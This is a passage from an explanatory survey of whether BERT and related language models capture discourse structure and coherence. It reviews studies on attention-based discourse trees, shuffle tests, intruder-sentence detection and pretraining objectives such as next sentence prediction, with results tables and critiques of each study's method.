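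The windows make it possible to build a tree for a document of any length, but BERT still cannot read a long document all at once. Tokens 1 and 600 never share a window, so BERT produces no weight between them. A window holds somewhat under 400 words, and ordinary documents are often longer. *Predicting Discourse Trees from Transformer-based Neural Summarizers* (Xiao, Huber and Carenini, 2021), which introduced the method for building trees, reports that articles in the main RST corpus average 549 words and documents in GUM, a corpus of many genres, average 874. BERT therefore never reads the opening of a typical GUM document together with its end. Yet joins between such distant parts are at the top of the tree, where an analyst records how the document is organised.

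Researchers also dispute whether attention weights reflect how a model reaches its output, as Wu and colleagues point out. A head may give a unit a high weight that has little effect on the final vectors. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring changes in BERT's output.

### Why the two scores look so different

Huber and Carenini score the two kinds of tree separately. The span score measures how many of the analyst's groups of units also appear in BERT's tree. The attachment score is the percentage of units attached to the right unit. The table gives both scores for the test documents in the two corpora. In the row for an attention head chosen on other documents, the losses that Huber and Carenini list in an appendix have been subtracted.

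| | RST corpus, spans | RST corpus, attachments | GUM, spans | GUM, attachments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching tree or left chain | 9.3 | 40.4 | 9.4 | 41.7 |
| Untrained BERT, best head | 25.5 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 12.4 |
| BERT, median head | 27.0 | 17.4 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT, head chosen on other documents | 34.1 | 40.4 | 32.6 | 45.2 |
| BERT, best head on the test documents | 35.7 | 45.3 | 33.0 | 45.2 |
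| Supervised parser | 72.0 | 71.2 | 58.6 | 56.7 |

On spans in the RST corpus, BERT's best attention head scores almost four times as high as the simple baseline, but on attachments it is ahead by only 4.9 points. BERT does about equally well on both tasks, and its lead is larger on spans because the baseline there is much lower.

Mara's four units show why. The analyst groups units 2 and 3, then adds unit 1, and finally unit 4. A right-branching tree groups each unit with everything after it, so it groups units 3 and 4, then units 2 to 4. The only group the two trees share is the whole text. In a long article, nearly all of the right-branching tree's groups run to the last sentence, which real groups seldom do. The chain also ignores the text's content, but two of its three links were right. Xiao and colleagues found that 53% of the links in the RST corpus join neighbours, and an earlier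 unit is often the head of the next, so the chain does well on real documents too.

The untrained network is a stronger baseline for spans. Its trees score 25.5, probably because they contain many small groups, some of which match by luck. BERT's best head closes about a fifth of the gap between that score and the supervised parser's. The result is similar for attachments, where the chain is the stronger baseline and BERT's best head closes about a sixth of the gap.

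Even BERT's 10-point lead over the untrained network on spans may have little to do with document structure. Articles in the RST corpus average 56.6 units in 22.5 sentences. Joining 56.6 units into a tree takes 55.6 joins, and if every sentence forms its own branch, about 34 of them fall inside sentences. A model could score around 61% by grouping the units within each sentence perfectly and getting every larger group wrong. BERT's 35.7% could come entirely from groups within sentences, and Huber and Carenini don't report scores by group size.

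Sentence boundaries alone can raise the score a great deal. Xiao and colleagues built trees from random numbers and scored them on a more generous version of the span measure. Requiring each sentence to form a complete branch raised the score from 58.6 to 74.1. BERT can find these boundaries from the full stops.

### Choosing the attention head

A more serious problem with the best-head scores is that Huber and Carenini tried all 144 heads on the test documents and reported the highest score, which they describe as an upper bound and not a realistic scenario. This selection raises scores even when no head has learned anything. In the untrained network, the best head scored 13.3 on attachments in the RST corpus and the median head 10.3, so selection alone added 3 points, compared with BERT's total lead of 4.9 points over the chain.

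They also repeated the test more fairly, choosing the head on a separate set of documents. They report that BERT's scores fell by 1.55 points on average. The most important drop was on attachments in the RST corpus, where the score fell by 4.9 points to 40.4, the same as the chain's.

The tie is unlikely to be a coincidence. Huber and Carenini also tested four versions of BERT that other people had fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of reviews or the logical relation between sentences. The best heads in these models scored between 41.8 and 42.9, but with a head chosen fairly, all four models scored 40.4 as well. The most likely explanation is that the chosen head in each model puts most weight on neighbouring text, so Eisner's algorithm turns its weights into a chain. Huber and Carenini note that the dependency trees resemble chains more than anything else they compared them with, though they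 made that comparison on GUM.

On GUM, the head chosen on other documents scored 45.2, as high as the best head on the test documents and 3.5 points above the chain. This is the most convincing result for BERT in either study, because selection on the test documents cannot have inflated it. It comes from only 20 documents, although they cover 12 genres, including some very different from newspaper prose. BART's encoder, with a head chosen the same way, scored 41.8 on GUM, level with the chain, and 39.0 on the RST corpus, slightly below it.

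The heads that best match discourse trees are distributed similarly in BERT and BART. Those with good span scores are mostly in the higher layers, while those with good attachment scores are spread more evenly. Largely the same heads score well after fine-tuning on different tasks, which Huber and Carenini take as a sign that the discourse information is general rather than learned anew for each task. But a head that always attends to the previous clause would be just as stable, so for dependency trees we can't conclude from stability whether a head captures discourse structure or only attends to the previous clause.

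They also found that supervised parsers miss more than 16% of the links that the language models' trees get right. This may not show additional knowledge of discourse, because the parsers get over 40% of the heads in GUM wrong, and a plain chain would also get some of those right.

### A further test on dialogue

Choosing a head normally requires some labelled trees. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (Li, Huber and colleagues, 2023) chooses one without them. It builds a tree from each head's weights and picks the head whose tree has the highest average weight on its links. A high average means that the head's weights strongly favour that tree.

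The tests used chat between players of an online game and were run mainly on BART. A baseline that attaches every unit to the previous one scored 56.8 F1. The automatically chosen BART attention head scored 56.6, and the best of all 192 heads scored 57.6. RoBERTa's chosen head scored 56.8, the same as the baseline. Supervised parsers reach 73.8.

In this study, BART's trees also contained about 20% of the links between units that are not neighbours, and about 41% of the distant links they proposed were right. The chain, which links only neighbours, finds none of these. The overall scores hide this difference because BART lost about as much by missing links between neighbours, which left the two scores nearly equal. Some of BART's attention weights therefore do reflect links between units that are not neighbours, though most of these links are short, and almost all the models failed on links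 longer than six units.

The researchers strengthened the effect by training BART to put shuffled dialogues back in order. When they used 50 labelled dialogues to help choose the attention head, BART scored 59.3 with this extra training and 57.4 without it. This suggests that attention weights can hold more structure than ordinary pretraining gives them. Nobody tested BERT on these dialogues, so the result is not evidence about BERT.

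### What the lead over the chain supports

With fairly chosen heads, BERT scores the same as the chain on attachments in newspaper articles and 3.5 points higher on GUM. With masking, BERT scores 7 points lower than the chain on abstracts. The GUM result suggests that at least one attention head follows the links in some kinds of text slightly better than a rule based on position alone. It doesn't show that the extra links it gets right are long, since a head could also gain points by recognising when a clause belongs with the next one instead of the previous one.

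BERT may still have information about whole documents that these trees don't show. Each tree comes from a single attention head or a single way of measuring impact, and the information could be spread over many heads. Huber and Carenini found that different heads of the same model produce different trees, and they suggest combining them. Zhu and colleagues trained a probe that recovered some features of RST trees, though only from texts that fit in one window.

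An attention head's weights could closely match an analyst's discourse tree without BERT using that head to process discourse. Researchers could test whether BERT uses it this way by copying the head's values from a run on an intact document into a run on a shuffled one, as Miao and Kan did for pairs of passages in GPT-2. If this changed BERT's predictions about a distant paragraph, it would be better evidence that BERT represents document structure than beating the chain baseline by a few more points.

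## Whether BERT can tell a coherent text from a damaged one

To grade a text, a model only has to score a sound text higher than a damaged one, which doesn't require anything like a discourse tree. The usual test is the shuffle test, in which a program randomly reorders the sentences of an article and the model has to pick out the original. Both versions contain the same words, so counting words doesn't help. Researchers still use this kind of damage. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026), the internal vectors of Qwen3.5-27B, a recent decoder model, registered shuffled sentences, but word counts did not.

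Only some of the evidence on this point comes from BERT. The rest comes from GPT-2, later encoders and networks older than BERT, and those findings may not hold for BERT.

### A near-perfect score that proves little

In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to tell original Wall Street Journal articles from shuffled ones. After only ten minutes of training on one graphics card, the model picked the original 97.8% of the time, compared with about 93% for the best earlier model. But the researchers doubt that this makes it a good judge of coherence.

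Their reason is that a model trained on shuffled text can learn to detect signs of shuffling. For example, a shuffled article may mention "Ms. Lee" before giving her full name, or open with "She asked the bank for a loan" before introducing anyone. A model that has learned to detect these slips will do very well on the test. But it may be useless on a text like the version of Mara's story that drifts to the bell foundry, because each sentence in that version follows on from the one before.

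In *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, Steen and Markert (2022) tested Laban and colleagues' released model on machine-written news summaries that experts had rated for coherence. Its scores were close to random. They could not find out why because the training code was unavailable, so the failure may have a technical cause.

### The shuffle test without training

Laban and colleagues argue that models should take the shuffle test zero-shot, with no training on shuffled text. For BERT and RoBERTa, they use the method of hiding each token in turn, but average the log probabilities of the hidden tokens instead of adding them up. They count the text with the lower score as the shuffled one. An article of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the model, so they tested only the base versions of the two encoders. GPT-2 usually needs a single run, because its score is the log probability of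 the text read from left to right. They cut every text off after 20 sentences and used overlapping windows for any that were still too long for a model. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model | Average | News | Bills (US legislation) | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.1 | 73.2 | 96.1 | 86.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.3 | 82.3 | 94.8 | 96.7 |
| GPT-2 base | 71.3 | 47.2 | 92.0 | 74.8 |
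| GPT-2 medium | 92.9 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 87.7 | 73.2 | 99.3 | 90.6 |

BERT-base's average of 85.1% is far above the 50% expected from guessing. No separate classifier was trained on the task, so BERT's own predictions must depend on the order of the sentences. BERT's training included NSP, which resembles the shuffle test, but RoBERTa did better without it, so the ability doesn't require NSP. This comparison can't show whether NSP helped BERT, because RoBERTa also learned from ten times as much text.

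The scores don't show how far this sensitivity to order reaches. Shuffling puts nearly every sentence next to the wrong neighbours, so BERT would give the shuffled text a lower score even if it used no context beyond the adjacent sentences to predict a hidden word.

The scores on news are also erratic. GPT-2 base scored slightly below chance, and GPT-2 large scored 18 points below GPT-2 medium, although Laban and colleagues conclude that larger models do better. In another of the paper's experiments, GPT-2 medium scored 95.3% on what appears to be the same news test, so gaps of a few points between models mean little.

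### Shuffling whole blocks

To make the test harder, Laban and colleagues kept neighbouring sentences together in blocks and shuffled the blocks. With blocks of three, Mara's story would become:

> The bank turned her down. But it offered her a used oven on lease. She reopened the bakery in May. Mara closed her bakery in March. She could not bake, because the oven had cracked. She asked the bank for a loan.

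Each half still reads normally, but the story now starts in the middle. In the next table, the second column shows how many joins between sentences a shuffle can break in a 20-sentence text, and the other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Sentences per block | Joins that can break | People, news | GPT-2 medium, news | GPT-2 medium, bills | GPT-2 medium, Reddit | GPT-2 medium, average |
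|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 89.5 | 94.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 94.5 | 91.4 | 98.0 | 76.9 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 84.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 96.0 | 87.4 | 95.9 | 59.1 | 80.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 94.5 | 53.8 | 77.9 |

Only GPT-2 medium was tested this way, so the fall from 94.5% to 77.9% doesn't show how BERT would perform. Larger blocks also leave less damage to detect, so the fall doesn't by itself show that the model cannot detect global coherence. Shuffling twenty sentences singly can break all 19 joins between them, while shuffling them in four blocks of five can break only three.

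A rough calculation shows how large a fall to expect from the loss of clues alone. Suppose each broken join lowers the damaged text's score by a random amount, with the same average and spread every time. With m broken joins, the average gap between the two versions grows in proportion to m, but its spread grows only in proportion to √m. The chance of a right answer is then

accuracy = Φ(r√m),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r is the average effect of one broken join divided by its spread. Some joins survive a shuffle by luck, so shuffling single sentences breaks about 18 joins on average and shuffling four blocks breaks about 2.3. With r fitted to the scores for single sentences, the formula predicts that GPT-2 medium will score 73% on news, 79% on bills and 67% on Reddit stories when the blocks have five sentences.

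On news and bills, GPT-2 medium did much better than that, scoring 85.3% and 94.5%. It may have picked up other signs of disorder, such as the opening of an article appearing in the middle or the numbered sections of a bill running out of sequence. On Reddit stories it did worse than predicted and hardly better than guessing. Shorter stories would not explain this, because the formula gives the same 67% for ten sentences. The model could be weak at judging stories, or the stories may make sense in more than one order. Laban and colleagues tested people only on news, so there is no human score on the stories to help decide between these explanations.

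On news, people scored 94% on blocks of five sentences, although they had no more clues than GPT-2 medium and the formula predicts 76%. They evidently did more than notice bad joins. They also took about 40% longer over blocks of three to five sentences than over smaller ones. GPT-2 medium scored 2 points below them on single sentences and 9 points below on blocks of five, so part of its drop on news comes from the model's own weakness. The human scores come from 100 articles for each block size, and some of the readers were the researchers.

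An experiment with an older network supports the idea that the number of clues matters. In *Rethinking Coherence Modeling*, Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2021) shuffled sentences only within windows of three. A network built on ELMo's vectors recognised the damaged article 67.3% of the time when one window was out of order, 76.1% with two and 81.2% with three. The kind of damage was the same each time. The network had more training examples for two windows than for one, but accuracy also rose by 5 points from two windows to three, where the number of examples was almost the same.

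A better test of global coherence would keep the number of broken joins fixed and vary how far the blocks move. If accuracy depended on the distance, the model would have to be using more than the joins.

### Which kinds of damage a model finds surprising

Shuffling damages many things at once, including pronouns, connectives and the order of events. Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, tested some of these separately. They compared a model's average surprisal per token in a coherent and a damaged version of a text, measured over either the same stretch in both versions or two alternative stretches. The model passes if its surprisal is higher for the damaged version. They tested two decoder models but not BERT. The two were the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and DialoGPT (345 million), a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations.

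| Damage | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All five sentences of a story shuffled | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| First four sentences shuffled, surprisal of the last one only | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Story with an implausible ending | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Full noun phrase where a news writer used a pronoun | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Speaker who contradicts an earlier statement | – | 0.59 |

GPT-2 usually recognised a fully shuffled story, but shuffling the first four sentences made the ending no more surprising. It seems to have detected the shuffling from the misplaced sentences themselves, without using the order of events to predict the ending. The test on endings may understate its ability, because Beyer and colleagues found that the last sentence sometimes still followed naturally after the shuffle. GPT-2 scored 0.72 when they ran the same test on dialogues.

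The low score for noun phrases may not be a failure, since "you can't see the man at the top of the ladder yet" is coherent, though clumsy where "him" would do. Beyer and colleagues did not collect human judgements, so it is unclear how high a good reader would score on any of these tests.

They also replaced connectives in speeches from the European Parliament and measured how surprising the next words became. GPT-2 averaged 0.96 when the original was "since" in its temporal sense, but only 0.61 when it was "as" in the sense of "because". (The paper reports 0.52 for "as", apparently because it divides the sum of six scores by seven.) The lowest single score, 0.28, came from replacing this "as" with "since", which can also mean "because", so the low score is hardly a failure. When "as" was a preposition, GPT-2 scored at least 0.98 with every replacement, but those replacements break the sentence's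 grammar, which a model can detect without relating two statements.

Both models are very small by current standards. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) reports that newer decoder models also assign lower probability to incoherent events in stories than to coherent ones.

### One wrong sentence among five

*Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling* (Shen, Mistica and colleagues, 2021) tests BERT itself on INSteD, a larger and harder version of DiscoEval's search for foreign sentences. The dataset has 106,352 openings of Wikipedia articles and 72,670 of CNN news stories, each three to eight sentences long, five on average. In almost half of them, a sentence from another document replaces one of the originals.

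To find intruders for a document, they took the ten most similar documents from the same source and drew a random sentence other than the first from each. They discarded any candidate worded too much like the sentence it would replace, because the swap often changed only a fact, such as whether a novel was the first or second in a trilogy. They then ran XLNet-large, fine-tuned for the task, on the remaining candidates. If some were hard for it to detect, they picked one of those.

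Taking the intruder sentence from a similar document makes it harder to find by topic alone. Shen and colleagues also tested whether intruders could be detected without context. When XLNet-large saw each Wikipedia sentence without its document, it classified 55.4% of the documents correctly, compared with 55.1% for always answering that there was no intruder. A model that does well on the full task must therefore be comparing the sentence with its surroundings.

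They fine-tuned every model to predict whether a given sentence was the intruder, using that sentence and the whole document as input. The table gives the percentage of documents that each model correctly classified as damaged or intact.

| Model | Wikipedia, trained on Wikipedia | Wikipedia, trained on CNN | CNN, trained on CNN | CNN, trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no intruder" | 57.3 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
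| BERT-base | 65.3 | 61.2 | 80.8 | 57.0 |
| BERT-large | 67.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 | 61.5 |
| XLNet-large | 72.9 | 62.8 | 96.9 | 80.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.1 | 63.7 | 96.0 | 88.3 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.7 | 66.6 | 96.9 | 89.1 |
| People | 66.6 | – | 74.0 | – |

BERT did worst of the pretrained transformers when trained and tested on the same source. On Wikipedia, BERT-large found only 27% of the intruders, though 71% of the sentences it flagged were intruders. It did much better on CNN stories when trained on them, but when trained on Wikipedia instead, it lost about two-thirds of its lead over the simple baseline. Most of what it learned about coherence in one kind of text didn't carry over to the other. ALBERT-xxlarge kept more than four-fifths of its lead on CNN stories when trained on Wikipedia, but it too lost most of its lead on Wikipedia when trained on CNN.

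ALBERT's success also depended on fine-tuning. When its parameters were frozen and only the classifier was trained, ALBERT-xxlarge did no better than always answering "no intruder", even though its original training included judging the order of segments. Shen and colleagues did not test BERT with frozen parameters.

They also fine-tuned ALBERT-xxlarge on the DiscoEval task, where BERT-Large's frozen vectors had scored 65.1% on Wikipedia passages. ALBERT reached 96.8%, close to the 98% of the one human reader. ALBERT is a different model from BERT-Large and processed the whole passage at once instead of one sentence at a time, so the gain can't be credited to fine-tuning alone. After training on the Ubuntu chat channel, ALBERT scored only 53.1% on the same Wikipedia passages.

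### Why the models beat people

On INSteD's Wikipedia documents, BERT-large detected intruder sentences as well as people did, and ALBERT-xxlarge beat people by 15 points. The human score is low because many intruder sentences don't visibly disrupt the text. Shen and colleagues examined 100 damaged documents and found that 27 contained nothing worse than a factual error. One intruder sentence, for example, places a 37-floor tower on a beachfront. Readers could only know this was wrong by looking it up, and they were told not to check facts.

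Five people judged each document. They were unanimous on 581 damaged documents, finding the intruder in only 177 and missing it in 404. (A table in the paper swaps these two counts, as its accuracy figures show.) Shen and colleagues examined a sample of 100 documents in which people had missed the intruder, and 93 required fact-checking to find it.

ALBERT-xxlarge found 170 of the 177 intruders that everyone saw, and it wrongly flagged only 73 of the 1,385 intact documents that everyone accepted. This is good evidence that a fine-tuned encoder can detect a real break in a short text. But ALBERT also found 181 of the intruders that everyone missed, nearly all of which required fact-checking. It was trained on Wikipedia and may have memorised the facts, or even the original sentences. Its lead over people therefore probably comes more from memory than from judging coherence.

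Shen and colleagues report accuracies of at least 87% for ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on documents where people could easily see the break, but they don't break down BERT's results this way. These documents average five sentences, so they can't show whether a model would detect that the end of a long article has nothing to do with its beginning.

### Changing a single word

To see which clues matter, Shen and colleagues edited about 100 intruder sentences by hand for each of eight kinds of change, such as replacing "she" with "he" or "but" with "therefore". Each edit adds a second fault to a sentence that already doesn't belong, so a model that detects the new fault should find the intruder more often. The table shows F1 on Wikipedia documents before and after five of these changes.

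| Change | BERT-large, trained on Wikipedia | BERT-large, trained on CNN | ALBERT-xxlarge, trained on Wikipedia | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of a pronoun | 26.5 → 91.8 | 23.9 → 93.9 | 74.0 → 99.4 | 35.8 → 89.2 |
| Past tense to future | 35.6 → 77.7 | 30.6 → 45.3 | 79.8 → 84.1 | 40.9 → 75.3 |
| Sentence negated | 34.5 → 66.7 | 28.8 → 33.0 | 79.5 → 82.4 | 40.4 → 77.2 |
| Implausible number | 32.5 → 63.7 | 19.6 → 31.3 | 63.9 → 74.3 | 37.3 → 61.5 |
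| Connective reversed | 51.9 → 69.2 | 38.2 → 36.8 | 83.5 → 81.9 | 40.5 → 49.2 |

BERT-large is excellent at detecting a pronoun of the wrong gender, whichever source it learned from. This requires it to connect sentences, since "he was out on parole within a few years" is wrong only if the text is about a woman. But BERT-large can do this by comparing "he" with an earlier "she", without working out how the statements are related.

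Reversing a connective is closer to a test of discourse relations, and the results are mixed. It raised BERT-large's score by 17 points after training on Wikipedia, compared with 9 points for people, but not at all after training on CNN. The CNN result fits what Pandia and colleagues found with masked connectives. However, even people gained little, so a reversed connective may just be a weak clue in a sentence that is already out of place. Some of the other edits don't test discourse at all, because they produce sentences that are odd in any context, such as "He did not appear in more than 400 films."

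### From artificial damage to real incoherence

Machine-written texts rarely have their sentences in random order, so a model that detects shuffling well may still judge these texts poorly. Mohiuddin and colleagues tested this with five coherence models, none of which used BERT. Three relied on tables showing which entities appear in each sentence and in what grammatical role, an idea based on centering theory, and one of them also used word vectors. The other two used word vectors instead of tables, in one case ELMo's. On the shuffle test, the five models scored between 81.6% and 93.2%.

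The researchers then had the models choose between a human translation and a machine translation of the same news article. Readers in a separate study generally found the human translation more coherent. The models scored between 43.4% and 54.8%, about the same as guessing, and the model that did best on the shuffle test did worst here. Their training explains much of this, because they had learned to detect the changes in sentence order that distinguish a shuffled article from the original, and the two translations have different sentences in the same order.

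Retraining on pairs of human and machine translations raised the ELMo-based model's score from 43.4% to 77.4%. The model may have learned to judge coherence, but it could also have learned to recognise the style of machine translation.

These models are too old to show how an encoder like BERT would transfer from shuffled texts to real ones. Steen and Markert's main experiment comes closer. After the released version of RoBERTa-large failed, they trained their own on shuffled news summaries and compared its scores with the expert ratings. For a set of summaries, Kendall's rank correlation is

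τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

leaving ties aside. Among summaries written by the same system, RoBERTa-large reached a τ of 0.26, which means it put about 63% of pairs in the right order. That was better than any other automatic measure they tried, but far below the 0.75 of the human rater who agreed least with the others.

Two older networks recognised more than 80% of shuffled summaries, but their scores were almost unrelated to the human ratings. Steen and Markert think this is because, in training, these networks compared each summary only with its own shuffled version, which has the same words and length. RoBERTa-large instead had to label each summary on its own as shuffled or intact, so it learned a standard that applied across different texts. Steen and Markert also tested pairs made of an intact summary and a shuffled version of a different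 one. RoBERTa-large could tell them apart whatever the difference in length, while one of the older networks scored the longer text higher even if it was the shuffled one.

Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2022), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, tried to improve the training itself. They used XLNet-base and compared each intact article D⁺ with five shuffled versions at once. If f is the coherence score that the model gives a text and τ is now a fixed margin, training minimises

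loss = −log [ exp f(D⁺) / (exp f(D⁺) + Σⱼ exp(f(Dⱼ⁻) − τ)) ],

which is small when the intact article scores well above all five. In the full version, the model repeatedly scores 50 shuffled versions of an article and trains on the five it currently rates highest, and so on its own worst mistakes. A second copy of XLNet, which changes more slowly, supplies further examples from other articles and keeps the training stable. Because this copy sees random excerpts of the intact articles, the model also learns not to depend on length.

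All the models in the table were trained on shuffled Wall Street Journal articles. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the more coherent text the higher score.

| Model | Shuffled news | Summaries | INSteD, CNN | INSteD, Wikipedia | Story endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older network with ELMo vectors | 94.1 | 46.3 | 67.2 | 56.0 | 49.4 |
| XLNet, frozen | 71.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 53.5 | 51.7 |
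| XLNet, fine-tuned on one shuffled version at a time | 98.2 | 64.8 | 92.0 | 70.9 | 71.8 |
| XLNet, full version | 98.6 | 67.2 | 93.4 | 72.0 | 74.6 |

The INSteD scores are not comparable with those of Shen and colleagues, because here the model receives the intact and the damaged document side by side. Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning XLNet in the ordinary way. The new training method adds 1 to 3 points on the other four tests. The frozen version does little better than guessing except on shuffled news and the CNN documents, so for XLNet, as for ALBERT, a simple classifier on top of the original vectors is not enough.

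The best kind of artificial damage depends on the texts that the model will judge. When Jwalapuram and colleagues trained XLNet on Wikipedia articles with intruder sentences from INSteD instead of shuffled versions of the same articles, its score on INSteD's Wikipedia test rose from 71.4% to 82.0%, but its score on summaries fell from 64.5% to 53.0%. *CoUDA* (2024) describes a coherence metric trained on both shuffled texts, for global coherence, and texts with unsuitable machine-written sentences, for local coherence. The metric scores the whole text and each pair of neighbouring sentences.

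The longest texts in this line of work are machine-written summaries of books and films, of about 35 to 40 sentences each. For *SNaC*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had people mark the coherence errors in 150 of them. The most common were characters who appear without introduction, references to things the reader has not been told about, and abrupt changes of scene. The researchers then trained T5-large in several ways and set each version's threshold so that 70% of the sentences it flagged contained a real error. A version trained on artificial damage much like INSteD's, in which a later sentence of the same summary replaces the next one, found 27% of the errors. A version trained on the human markings found 73%, with only slightly more training examples. Even for abrupt changes of scene, which the artificial damage was meant to imitate, the two versions found 35% and 84%.

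## Why the limits arise: training task, context window or model size

BERT's difficulties with discourse could come from its training task, from how little text it can read at once (its context window), or from its size and design. If the training task is the cause, an encoder of the same size should improve when trained on a harder task. If the context window is the cause, BERT should handle short texts but fail on long ones. If BERT is too small, larger models with similar training should do clearly better.

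### Next sentence prediction and topic

A model may be able to solve NSP by topic alone, without learning about discourse. Suppose the first segment holds the first three sentences of Mara's story, and the second holds either the other three or a passage about penguins. A model can tell the two options apart because only the story mentions a bank and a bakery. ALBERT's segment-order task removes this clue because both segments always come from the same document. To reject the swapped version of Mara's story, a model has to notice, for example, that "The bank turned her down" is a strange way to begin.

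Lan and colleagues compared the tasks by training the base version of ALBERT three times. The last column is the average score over five standard tests of question answering, inference and sentiment.

| Second training task | Accuracy on NSP | Accuracy on segment order | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 53.3 | 79.0 |
| NSP | 90.5 | 52.0 | 79.2 |
| Segment order | 78.9 | 86.5 | 80.1 |

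The model trained on next sentence prediction (NSP) did no better than chance at predicting segment order, while the model trained on segment order did fairly well at NSP. Lan and colleagues conclude that NSP teaches a model only to detect changes of topic.

That may be too strong. They seem to have tested each model with the classifier it learned in training. NSP training includes no swapped pairs, so an NSP classifier would accept two segments about the same bakery in either order, even if the underlying vectors recorded the order. When Chen and colleagues trained a new classifier on frozen vectors from BERT-base, it put two neighbouring sentences in the right order 68.5% of the time. BERT's vectors therefore hold some information about order, though it may come from filling in masked words rather than from NSP.

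Liu and colleagues dropped NSP from RoBERTa after a similar comparison, in which they trained models of BERT-base's size on BERT's original text. With NSP, the model scored 64.2% on RACE, a reading test from English exams in China, and 84.0% on MNLI. Without NSP, and with each input taken from a single document, it scored 65.6% and 84.7%. The gain could come from longer stretches of real text rather than from removing the task, because half of the inputs for NSP consist of two unrelated pieces, whereas the new inputs were continuous passages of up to 512 tokens. When they kept NSP but used pairs of single sentences, the scores fell to 63.0% and 82.9%, which also suggests that longer passages help. They suspect that the model could no longer learn links between distant parts of a text. None of their tests measures discourse directly.

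Shi and Demberg (2019), in *Next Sentence Prediction helps Implicit Discourse Relation Classification within and across Domains*, tested discourse by fine-tuning BERT-base to choose which of 11 relations holds between passages with no connective. Some versions of the model first had extra training on unlabelled text of the same kind as the test text, either with masked words alone or with masked words and NSP. The first two columns of scores use two common ways of dividing the PDTB into training and test articles. The third uses ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each part of the corpus in turn.

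| Extra training | PDTB, first split | PDTB, second split | PDTB, cross-validation | Biomedical articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1 | 53.3 | 49.3 | 63.0 |
| Masked words | 53.4 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 65.0 |
| Masked words and NSP | 54.8 | 53.2 | 49.4 | 66.0 |

Adding NSP helped by 1 to 2 points on three of the tests and made no difference in cross-validation. On the second split, it only reversed the drop caused by the extra training on masked words. All three versions started from a BERT already trained on NSP, so the experiment can't show how BERT would perform without NSP.

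Shi and Demberg argue that NSP helps a model form expectations about what comes next, but the scores for cause on the first split don't fit this explanation. Cause should be among the relations that gain most, since a reader who learns of a cracked oven expects to hear about its consequences. Instead, its F1 went from 0.61 to 0.60 with NSP, while contrast rose from 0.51 to 0.55. The effect of NSP is also small compared with BERT's lead of 5 to 8 points over the best earlier systems, so most of that lead must have another source.

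### Training on order and distance

In *Pretraining with Contrastive Sentence Objectives Improves Discourse Performance of Language Models*, Iter, Guu and colleagues (2020) at Stanford and Google trained BERT-base further with a harder objective, CONPONO. The model receives a passage, the anchor, and has to find the text k sentences before or after it. For example, a text might read "She asked the bank for a loan. The bank turned her down. But it offered her a used oven on lease." If the first sentence is the anchor and the model has to find the text two sentences after it (k = 2), the right answer is the third sentence. The second sentence is wrong because it is only one sentence away (k = 1).

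The encoder reads the anchor alone to produce a vector c, then reads the anchor together with each candidate s to produce a vector t(s). The score of a candidate for distance k is

f_k(s) = exp(t(s)ᵀ W_k c),

where W_k is a matrix that the model learns for that distance. Training minimises

loss = −log [ f_k(true text) / Σₛ f_k(s) ],

with the sum running over 32 candidates. One is the true text, three come from elsewhere in the same document, and 28 come from other documents. A model that recognised only the topic could rule out the 28 but would then have to guess among four. In practice, the anchors had four sentences and the candidates three. The model also went on filling in masked words, and without that task its later scores were lower.

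For comparison, Iter and colleagues trained another copy of BERT-base on an order task like ALBERT's, using the same number of examples. The table gives accuracy on DiscoEval. The last two columns show versions of CONPONO trained only on adjacent text and on distances up to two, respectively.

| Task | BERT-base | BERT-base, order task | CONPONO, distance 1 | CONPONO, distances 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
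| Position of a moved sentence | 53.1 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 60.7 |
| Order of two sentences | 68.5 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 76.8 |
| Foreign sentence | 58.9 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 72.9 |
| Abstract or body of a paper | 80.3 | 80.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| Relation, connective deleted | 41.9 | 42.7 | 42.8 | 42.9 |
| Relation, no connective in the original | 42.4 | 40.5 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| Label in an RST tree | 58.8 | 63.8 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
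| Average | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 63.0 |

The scores for plain BERT-base come from Chen and colleagues, who encoded each sentence separately. Iter and colleagues let the encoder read sentences together on most of the tasks, which could account for part of the 5-point gap. The copy trained on sentence order is a fairer comparison because it had the same starting point and inputs as CONPONO. CONPONO scores 7 points higher than this copy on finding the position of a moved sentence and almost 5 points higher on ordering two sentences, but slightly lower on RST labels. On relations that never had a connective, CONPONO scores 4.4 points higher than the copy but only 2.5 points higher than plain BERT, because training on order had lowered the copy's score.

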